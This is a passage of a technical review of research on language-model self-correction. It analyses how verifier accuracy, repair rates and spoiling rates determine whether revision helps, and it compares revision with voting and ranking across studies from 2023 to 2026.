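The formula for the gain, which the background gave without a derivation, explains this pattern. With p for first-answer accuracy, TNR and 1 − TPR for the shares of wrong and right solutions that the verifier flags, and c and d for the refiner's repair and spoiling rates, right answers after one round come from three groups:

- right solutions that the verifier accepted: p · TPR
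- right solutions that it flagged and the refiner left right: p · (1 − TPR) · (1 − d)
- wrong solutions that it flagged and the refiner repaired: (1 − p) · TNR · c

Adding these and subtracting the original accuracy p gives

$$\Delta = (1-p)\cdot \text{TNR}\cdot c \;-\; p\cdot(1-\text{TPR})\cdot d$$

The first term is the share of errors the verifier catches times the repair rate, so a better refiner helps little if the verifier catches few errors.

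The formula is exact only if c and d describe the solutions that the verifier flagged. A different verifier flags different solutions, so c and d can change even when the refiner doesn't.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, rearrange the same formula into a break-even condition. (They use "TPR" for the share of wrong solutions flagged, the reverse of its meaning here.) Revision raises accuracy only if

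$$\frac{\text{TNR}}{1-\text{TPR}} \;>\; \frac{p\,d}{(1-p)\,c}$$

Similarly, revising a single solution raises expected accuracy if the chance that it is wrong exceeds d/(c + d), assuming that the repair and spoiling rates are the same for every solution. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a system for financial questions that works this way. The system measures the repair and spoiling rates of each kind of edit in advance, and keeps the draft unless some edit has a positive expected gain.

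The formula also predicts results well when researchers measure its parts separately. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, had language models state molecular formulas, checked them against chemical databases and sent the mismatches back with the correct value. The models' first attempts were wrong 22% of the time, the verifier caught 82% of those errors, and the models repaired 97% of the ones it caught. If we ignore false alarms, these rates predict a remaining error rate of 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

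### What each verifier flagged

Zhang and colleagues report how often each verifier called for a revision and how often the answer was right afterwards. Together with the accuracies, these figures determine how many right and wrong solutions each verifier flagged.

Take GPT-4 judging LLaMA's GSM8K solutions. It flagged 63.3% of them, and 15.6% of those were right after revision, which is 9.9% of the whole test. If every flagged solution had been wrong to begin with, final accuracy would have been 37.2 + 9.9 = 47.1%. It was 41.4%, so the other 5.7 points must be solutions that were already right when GPT-4 flagged them. That is 15% of LLaMA's right solutions, and the rest of the flags cover 92% of its wrong ones. The same arithmetic gives the other rates:

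| Model and test | Verifier | Wrong solutions flagged | Right solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GSM8K | Own | 27% | 5% |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92% | 15% |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | Own | 7% | 1% |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | GPT-4 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | Own | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92% | 13% |
| Gemma, CommonsenseQA | Own | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma, CommonsenseQA | GPT-4 | 85% | 16% |

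These reconstructed rates reproduce, to within about 0.2 points, the F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the verifiers. They also agree with the paper's confusion matrices for LLaMA on GSM8K, where GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong solutions ("false positives") than LLaMA's own verifier. The reconstructed rates imply that LLaMA's verifier accepted about 600 of LLaMA's 828 wrong solutions, and GPT-4 accepted about 70.

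Self-correction gained 8.5 points less on GSM8K with the model's own verifier than with the answer key, mainly because the model's verifier missed errors. It also flagged some correct solutions, but these make up less than 2% of the test. Even if the refiner had made all of them wrong, missed errors would still account for at least 6.7 of the 8.5 points.

False alarms, where GPT-4 flagged correct solutions as wrong, probably explain most of the gap between GPT-4 and the answer key as verifiers. Accuracy was 4.6 points lower with GPT-4, and the wrong solutions it missed make up 5.2% of the test. With the answer key, the refiner repaired 14% of wrong solutions. At that rate, the missed errors account for only 0.7 points of the gap. The other 3.9 points are correct answers that the refiner spoiled, about two thirds of the correct answers it received. Such a high rate is plausible because SCORE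 trains the refiner only on wrong solutions, so it never learns to leave a solution unchanged.

Of the GSM8K solutions that LLaMA's own verifier flagged, 91% were wrong, the same proportion as for GPT-4, but LLaMA's verifier flagged far fewer solutions. The threshold for flagging helps to explain why. If the refiner repairs 14% of wrong solutions and spoils 68% of right ones, revising a solution raises expected accuracy only when the chance of an error is above 0.68/(0.14 + 0.68), or 83%. A weak verifier seldom assigns a probability that high, so a threshold tuned for final accuracy leaves most errors unflagged. If the refiner had spoiled fewer right answers, it would have been worth flagging more solutions with the same verifier.

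The errors that LLaMA's own verifier did flag were also harder to fix. At the average repair rate of 14%, the refiner would have repaired 2.4% of the test set, but at most 2.1% was right after revision, even counting solutions that were already right and stayed right. This may be because the verifier was most confident about solutions to problems far beyond the model's ability.

### How strong the successful verifier was

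GPT-4 was far more capable than either generator and could solve most GSM8K problems itself. Using its answers directly would work better than having it supervise LLaMA's revisions, which reached only 41.4%. The experiment measures how much good verdicts help, but it doesn't show that a verifier roughly as strong as the generator would be enough.

A second experiment included a verifier of intermediate strength. Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA on its own right solutions, a technique called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This raised its GSM8K accuracy from 37.2% to 42.7% with no verifier at test time, a bigger gain than GPT-4's verdicts had brought the original model. They then trained a new refiner on this model's mistakes and compared five verifiers:

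| Verifier | Verifier's F1 | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.7% |
| Own | 47.3 | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5, ten verdicts combined | 63.6 | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% |
| Answer key | 100.0 | 51.4% |

(The paper's text gives 45.1% for GPT-4 in place of the 46.3% in its table.)

GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score than the model's own verifier, but using it as the verifier lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, from 42.7%. The refiner must have spoiled at least 26% of the initially correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 must have flagged at least that many. It probably flagged many more. If the refiner again spoiled about two thirds of the correct solutions it received, the reported F1 and accuracy are consistent with GPT-3.5 flagging about 86% of wrong solutions and 64% of correct ones.

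F1 does not capture this problem because it measures only the verifier's verdicts, not what the refiner does after them. The scores here average the F1 for recognising right solutions and the F1 for recognising wrong ones. A verifier that accepted everything would score about 30 and leave accuracy unchanged, while one that flags most solutions can score twice as high and seriously reduce accuracy if the refiner spoils right answers more often than it repairs wrong ones.

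A detection rate on its own can mislead in the same way. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors but corrected only 27%. Without the false-alarm rate, the 82% doesn't show whether to trust the model's verdicts.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and the model's own verifier is not entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold of the model's own verifier to protect final accuracy, while GPT-3.5 gave only a right-or-wrong verdict. Combining ten GPT-3.5 verdicts recovered 6.6 of the 11.2 points lost. Setting a threshold on the share of "wrong" verdicts might have prevented much of the loss, since a strict enough threshold would have flagged almost nothing.

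In these results, which cover one dataset and one refiner, the break-even point for prompted verifiers lies somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was stronger than the generator, LLaMA-2-13B, so a modest advantage was not enough to break even here.

### Ranking ten solutions and judging one

The verifier that was almost useless for revision helped a good deal with choosing among solutions. Zhang and colleagues had each small model write ten solutions per problem, then took a vote weighted by the verifier's probabilities.

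| | LLaMA, GSM8K | LLaMA, MATH subset | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 37.2% | 23.8% | 36.3% | 27.1% |
| One solution, revised | 37.5% | 23.8% | 36.7% | 27.1% |
| Weighted vote of ten | 44.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% | 34.3% |
| Weighted vote of ten, with revision | 46.0% | 29.8% | 41.1% | 35.9% |

With LLaMA on GSM8K, the weighted vote gained 7.1 points and revision gained 0.3, although both used the same verifier. Some of the 7.1 points would have come from voting alone. Zhang and colleagues found the weighted vote better than a plain majority vote, but they don't say by how much. The first version of their paper reports 44.6% for taking the highest-scoring solution, so the result doesn't depend on voting.

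Even a fairly weak verifier can rank solutions well, because ranking uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the scores for right and wrong solutions form two bell curves of equal width. If a verifier flags 27% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones, the centers of the curves are about 1.1 standard deviations apart, and a random right solution scores above a random wrong one 78% of the time. If four of ten solutions to a problem are right and the scores are independent, the top-scoring solution is right about 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a random pick. But no threshold on these scores would catch most of the errors without also flagging many right solutions.

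The measured gain was much smaller than that calculation suggests. For some problems, none of the ten solutions is right, so no ranking can help. The verifier may also have partly learned to recognise hard problems. This would help it separate right from wrong solutions across the whole test, but not among ten solutions to the same problem.

Ranking can also select a correct answer that the generator has already written, while revision has to produce a new one. The refiner corrected only 14% of LLaMA's wrong GSM8K solutions, so revision could reach at most 46.0% accuracy even with perfect verdicts. Using the weak verifier to choose among ten samples came within two points of that.

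Verifier errors also do less harm in ranking than in revision. If the verifier gives a correct solution a low score in ranking, another correct solution can still be selected. In revision, the same error causes the refiner to revise the only correct solution, probably making it wrong.

Ranking is slower than revision, however. In the first version of the paper, sampling and ranking ten solutions took 4.5 times as long as writing one, while revision took 1.3 times as long.

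The last row of the table combines the two methods. The refiner rewrote every solution that scored below a threshold, and the rewrites replaced the originals in the vote. Accuracy rose in three of the four columns and fell by two problems in the other. The revisions required extra computation, so a fair comparison would use a weighted vote over more than ten fresh samples, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

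### Verifiers of the same size, trained differently

It is tempting to set these results beside those of the outcome-supervised value model (OVM) and conclude that final-answer labels are good for search and bad for revision. But the two verifiers differed in more than their use:

| | OVM (Yu, Gao and Wang) | Own verifier (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Fine-tuned on GSM8K | Prompted with a few examples |
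| Samples per training question | 100 | 10 |
| Where the label applies | Every token | The end of the solution |
| Loss | Squared error, plus next-token prediction | Right-or-wrong classification, weighted to balance the classes |
| Scores partial solutions | Yes | No |

Choosing among 20 solutions with OVM added about 27 points for Llama2-7B on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues' verifier added about 7 points for a 13-billion-parameter model choosing among ten solutions. Even allowing for the fewer samples and different generator, their verifier was probably the weaker scorer. The comparison between ranking and revision within their paper is better evidence because both use the same verifier.

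A verifier can be stronger without being larger. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) also used LLaMA-2-chat 13B and GSM8K, and trained only on final answers. They first improved the generator by repeatedly training it on its own correct solutions, and they copied the final-answer label to every step. Their verifier judged 85% of finished solutions correctly on a test with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Under the bell-curve assumption, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues would have reached about 73% at its best threshold.

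If a verifier caught 85% of LLaMA's wrong solutions and accepted 85% of its right ones, the formula would give a gain of 3.7 points with the repair and spoiling rates estimated above, close to GPT-4's 4.2. Nobody has paired that verifier with the SCORE refiner, but the calculation suggests that the poor result for self-verification had as much to do with how Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier as with its size.

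In their best system, Havrilla and colleagues used the verifier to choose among several answers instead of judging a single draft. One refiner rewrote the draft from the beginning, another from the first suspected error, and the verifier chose among the draft and the two revisions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, a larger gain than when the verifier chose among three independent attempts. Because the original draft remained an option, a bad revision did harm only if the verifier preferred it.

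Havrilla and colleagues also found that a verifier's training affects whether it is better at judging an answer or at finding the error. They trained a second verifier that counted a step as good if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. On GSM8K, it was more accurate than the first at judging individual steps (81% against 73%) but less accurate at judging final answers (80% against 85%). They argue that the first verifier is weaker on steps because its score is a value estimate, which can be low even for a sound step, so it marks some sound steps as wrong. This makes its estimates of future success a poor guide to where a revision should start, although they are useful for steering a search.

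### Newer models and better feedback

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, repeated the basic design with a newer model and much harder problems. They kept the generator, Qwen3-8B, fixed and swapped the verifiers. The generator revised its answer until the verifier accepted it, up to 20 times. They labeled problems "Hard" if Qwen3-8B solved them in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and "Hardest" if it never solved them in 32 attempts.

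Qwen3-8B without further training was a poor verifier: its scores rose from round to round, but accuracy did not. Reinforcement learning on whether its verdicts were right, which again uses only final answers, helped slightly. The method that worked applied SCORE's technique to the verifier instead of the refiner. Wu and Raghunathan showed the model a reference solution, recorded how it judged and criticised an attempt, and trained it to respond the same way without the reference. They also added some training on verdicts.

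With this verifier, accuracy after the last round reached 27.4% on the Hard problems, compared with 20.6% with the untrained verifier. On the Hardest problems it reached 5.5%, about double the untrained verifier's result. The larger Qwen3-32B, without a verifier, scored 17.8% on the Hard problems and 2.7% on the Hardest. A 4-billion-parameter verifier, half the generator's size, did nearly as well on the Hard problems after the same training (26.4%). So a small model can supervise its own revisions if its training includes reference solutions, although most of these problems remained unsolved.

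This experiment also separated the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation, which the SCORE experiments could not do. Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with those of the answer key and varied only the feedback. Comments from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on Hard problems by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Even when every verdict is right, a better verifier can still improve accuracy through its comments on what went wrong.

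Chemistry experiments by Polat and colleagues show how much the information in a verifier's feedback can matter. When their verifier flagged an error, it also supplied the correct value from a database, and the models repaired 80–97% of flagged errors. The detection rate varied much more, from 19% to 94% depending on the type of claim, so it determined how much accuracy improved. For formation energy, where detection was only 19%, they added a second detector that flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed. Detection rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector raised many false alarms and could not supply the correct value, and only 46% of the answers it flagged were correct after revision.

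Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier limits self-correction more than the refiner does. Their figures support the narrower claim that the verifier was the first obstacle, because no change to the refiner helped until the verdicts improved. Replacing LLaMA's own verifier with the answer key raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.5 points. With the key as the verifier, replacing the prompted refiner with the trained one raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Even with both improvements, 54% of the answers were still wrong, and only a better refiner could have fixed those.

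Recent papers report separately how many wrong answers self-correction repairs and how many right answers it damages. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports results for a standard method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answers. This method repaired 17.3% of wrong answers and damaged 4.5% of right ones, for a net gain of 8.1 points. The method in *BiVerify* (2026) repaired 261 wrong answers and damaged 22 right ones, which raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%.

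A grading program marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in the expected format, so a second attempt can score higher just by fixing the format, without any improvement in reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured this in 12 combinations of model and task where the first answer was often unreadable, and found that changes in format affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two effects. SCORE trains on solutions with a fixed format, so some of the 14% of errors that its refiner repaired may have been formatting errors.

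## Self-correction by prompting alone, from 2023 to 2026

The refiner in the SCORE experiments learned to revise from thousands of examples, but many systems skip this training and prompt a model to answer, look for mistakes and answer again. In 2023, several papers reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues reran some of those experiments and found that the gains disappeared when the model had to judge its own answers.

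### Revision with and without the answer key

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B. Each round of revision took two prompts, one for a review and one for a new answer, and each model had up to two rounds. The earlier papers had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. Huang and colleagues repeated that set-up with two of the models, then took the key away. (A dash marks a combination they did not test.)

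| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | Revised alone, one round | Revised alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
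| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | – | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | – | 37.5% | 36.5% |

As in the SCORE experiments, the answer key helped on CommonsenseQA by ruling out wrong options. Two random guesses among the remaining options would correct half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

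Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In one problem, someone eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake and replaced the answer with a wrong one.

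That prompt assumes there is a problem to find, which may explain some of the damage. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 were tested with a neutral prompt, which said the answer could be right or wrong, and two alternatives. With the mildest wording ("Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation"), GPT-4-Turbo scored half a percentage point below its first answers on both tests, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K. The experiments therefore show serious harm for the weaker models, but little more than a lack of improvement for GPT-4-Turbo.

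Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent gains. One was unfair comparison between methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

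A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look effective. In one task, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

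They limited their negative conclusion to reasoning. They suggested that revision might still improve style or safety, because models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding errors in their own reasoning.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model that revises badly might be bad at finding mistakes, at repairing them, or at both. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of swapped objects. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from a list of four at the fourth step. People marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly, while a program marked most of the solutions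 to the fifth.

Five models then had to identify the step with the first mistake, or report that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9%. Asking about each step separately, rather than once about the whole solution, made the models more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra prompt adds a chance of a false alarm.

To test repair, they cut each flawed solution just before the marked mistake, then had PaLM 2 write a different step there and finish the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a random step.

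| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
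| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location of the mistake clearly helped. But retrying from a random point still fixed about half as many wrong answers on most tasks, and even with the true location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 received no explanation of the mistake, so "correcting" an error here means trying again from a sound starting point.

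Simulations suggested that on most tasks, correction would fix more answers than it broke once mistakes were located correctly 60–70% of the time. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes on four tasks and tested it on the fifth. It was right 6% to 38% of the time, which was usually better than prompting the much larger PaLM 2 but well below the 60–70% needed.

The experiment is limited evidence about self-correction. Its tasks are artificial, and PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so GPT-4's score measures how well it finds another model's mistakes rather than its own.

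### Locating errors by numbered thoughts

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could find their own mistakes if their solutions were easier to refer back to. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one short "thought" per paragraph. If a check rejects the answer, the model gives the number of the first faulty thought. The system then deletes everything from that thought onwards and has the model continue from there. This can happen up to ten times.

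At first, the model's answers were checked against the answer key. The model was told when its answer was wrong but had to find the error itself. In one run, Qwen-32B had to compute the distance between two parallel lines. After a wrong answer, it marked its fourth thought as the error, kept a faulty third thought and produced another wrong answer. It then marked the third thought as the error, chose a different method and got the right answer, 7.

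Under these conditions, accuracy across six tests of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge rose by 15 to 31 points for eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. These figures don't measure self-correction in normal use. A system that can retry up to ten times and stops when its answer matches the key gets credit for any lucky attempt, especially on the three multiple-choice tests. A fair baseline would be the chance that at least one of 11 independent answers is right, which Samanta and colleagues don't report.

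One experiment compared Thought-ICS, in which the model identifies an error by the number of the thought, with a version in which the model had to quote the faulty passage word for word. Numbered thoughts raised final accuracy by 12 points more than quoting did for LLaMA-3B and 10 points more for Qwen-7B, but by only 1 to 2 points more for Qwen-14B, Qwen-32B and LLaMA-70B. The two small models also failed most often to give a quotation that the program could match (46% and 58% of attempts), and each failure used up a retry. Much of their advantage with numbered thoughts may therefore come from having an easier way to identify a step. Where both versions gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late 25% of the time with numbered thoughts and 30% without. The reference locations came from three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases.

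The unaided results are much weaker. In the unaided version that did best on average, the model wrote questions about its solution, answered them without looking at the solution, and then gave a verdict. It also carried its comments into the next attempt. The table weights all 540 problems equally and includes a majority vote over ten answers from a separate set of runs.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | First answer | After self-correction | Vote of ten |
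|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 54% | 24% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 35% | 10% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| LLaMA-8B | 76% | 32% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 52% | 10% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79% | 9% | 58.1% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 46% | 8% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| LLaMA-70B | 43% | 7% | 62.2% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 4% | 62.6% | 84.8% | 69.8% |

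Voting did at least as well as self-correction for all six LLaMA and Qwen models, and far better for the three smallest. Generating nine further answers for voting would have taken roughly 0.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens as self-correction. A similar method that rewrites the whole solution did better than self-correction for LLaMA-3B (30.2%) and Qwen-7B (50.9%), but still worse than voting.

Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models gained a lot, and only they caught most of their errors while rarely flagging correct answers. An ordinary method that critiques the whole solution and rewrites it did nearly as well with both GPT-OSS models, so numbered thoughts were not the reason for the gains.

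Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. GPT-OSS normally reasons at length before it answers, but Samanta and colleagues left its reasoning stage empty when the models wrote solutions, so that all the reasoning would be visible. First answers averaged about 550 tokens, while checking took 10,000 to 14,000 tokens per problem. GPT-OSS-120B's score on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 28% to 83%. The model may have been solving these problems properly for the first time while checking them.

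### What a model detects about its own errors

The models in that table gave their verdicts in words. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked inside the network for information missing from the verdict. They tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 short-answer trivia questions. The model always gave its most likely answer, so a better second attempt could not be due to random sampling.

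Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of those it had accepted. Roughly a third of these changes produced the right answer. Accuracy improved because Gemma rarely rejected a right answer, but the gain was small because it missed about two-thirds of its errors.

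Kumaran and colleagues then recorded Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the line break just after the answer. A simple classifier trained on these activations could predict which wrong answers Gemma would later reject. It ranked a rejected answer above an accepted one 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the best combination of outward signals, such as the model's stated confidence. The activations preceded the request to check the answer, so whether Gemma would reject it was largely settled before the request.

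Another experiment tested whether the model uses this information. Scrambling the answer in the input almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at only the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability.

The activations also weakly indicated which errors Gemma could fix. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence did not usefully predict whether the new answer would be right (52%, where guessing gives 50%). The classifier reached 61%, and about 77% in a similar test on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. A system could in principle use this signal to revise only the answers it is likely to fix, though 61% is too weak to save much effort. It is unclear how far the finding extends to mathematics, since these answers involved no written reasoning.

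### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report the strongest evidence against the pessimism of 2023. They chose tasks on which a second look seemed likely to help. One was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. Another was BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Five models revised their own answers with no outside signal:

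| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

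When Mistral Large revised its answers to satisfiability problems, it corrected about half of the wrong ones and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected wrong answers on 8.5% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.8%.

To see why some tasks gained more than others, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each BBEH task for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. A task's average gain across the five models correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both, lost 4.3 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles (a kind of logic puzzle), which scored 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for ease of checking.

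That result suggests another explanation for the BBEH gains. The first prompt for the short-answer questions described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and required an exact string, while the revision prompt invited it to reason. A model that reasons only on its second attempt will do better on puzzles that need reasoning, whether or not it can find its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues had criticised earlier work for a similar imbalance between prompts. This explanation is weaker for satisfiability, where the first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula.

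Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with voting or repeated sampling that used the same amount of computation, so their results show that revision beat a single answer but not that it was the best use of the extra computation. None of the five models is a small language model. Revision did not help every model on every task. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its score fell by about a tenth.

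### Repaired formatting that looks like better reasoning

Some apparent gains from revision are only repairs to an answer's format. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part covers cases where the program could read both answers. The recovered part covers right answers that replaced unreadable ones. The lost part, which is zero or negative, covers right answers replaced by unreadable ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA is the source of the trivia questions in the Gemma study. Here are some of their results for small and mid-sized models, in percentage points.

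| Model and test | Total change | Content | Formatting (recovered and lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

When the 2-billion-parameter model reconsidered its answers on MMLU, its changes to readable answers did more harm than good. Without the split, it would seem to gain 8 points from reconsidering.

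The first set of prompts had made revision look harmful instead. Models sometimes copied a placeholder such as "<answer>" literally, or ran out of space before stating an answer. With those prompts, the same model lost 5.3 points on MMLU, again almost entirely because of formatting. It lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, 9 of which came from changes in content rather than formatting.

When an unreadable answer becomes readable on the second attempt, the model may also have changed its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both attempts and forced the model to end each one with a valid answer, such as an option letter. In the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part attributed to content. The 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, still above the content estimate of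 0.7. Some of the change counted as formatting also comes from solutions that ran out of space on the first attempt and had more room on the second.

The remaining effect of revision depended on model size. At 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, revision changed 4% to 20% of readable answers and did net harm in five of six cases. Between 4 and 12 billion parameters, models changed almost none of their readable answers on mathematics and most multiple-choice tests, so revision neither helped nor harmed. TriviaQA was an exception, with content gains of 3.0 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.7 at 9 billion. The contrast between sizes rests on only four Qwen models. The revised prompts also told models to be brief, which may have made them less likely to reconsider their answers.

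Chen and colleagues also tried a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise to change it. The prompt's inventors had reported a gain with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy stayed about the same. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.5%, then recovered to 88.2% after a further prompt to choose between its two answers.

### Which claims from 2023 still hold

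The claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is now too broad. GPT-OSS gained 16 to 22 points on a mixture of tests, and all five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on satisfiability. But the claim still mostly holds for small models. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, Samanta and colleagues report an unaided gain of 6.5 points for LLaMA-3B and no more than about 3 for any other. Those gains may include repaired formatting. When Chen and colleagues counted only problems where both answers were readable, they found gains of at most 1 point on mathematics and multiple-choice tests, and their smallest models usually lost accuracy. Gains were somewhat larger on short factual questions, up to 3 points in the same study and nearly 4 for the larger Gemma.

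When revising their answers, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 lost up to half of their accuracy because they abandoned right answers. Most newer models keep their right answers but also accept many of their wrong ones, so revision has little effect. Prompts that push a model to doubt its answers would have been harmful in 2023, but may now be worth testing on models that miss most of their wrong answers and rarely reject right ones.

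Tyen and colleagues were right that finding mistakes is the first obstacle. The GPT-OSS results fit their view, since the models with the most reliable verdicts gained the most. But repair is also a limit. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong about two times in three.

The 2023 critique's demand for fair baselines has held up better than its other points. Voting matched or beat self-correction for six of the eight models that Samanta and colleagues tested, and nobody has yet shown that self-correction beats several fresh attempts on satisfiability problems. GPT-OSS-20B gained four times as much as the larger LLaMA-70B, which suggests that how a model learned to reason and check matters more than how many parameters it has.

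## Measurements across model pairs: how strong a verifier must be

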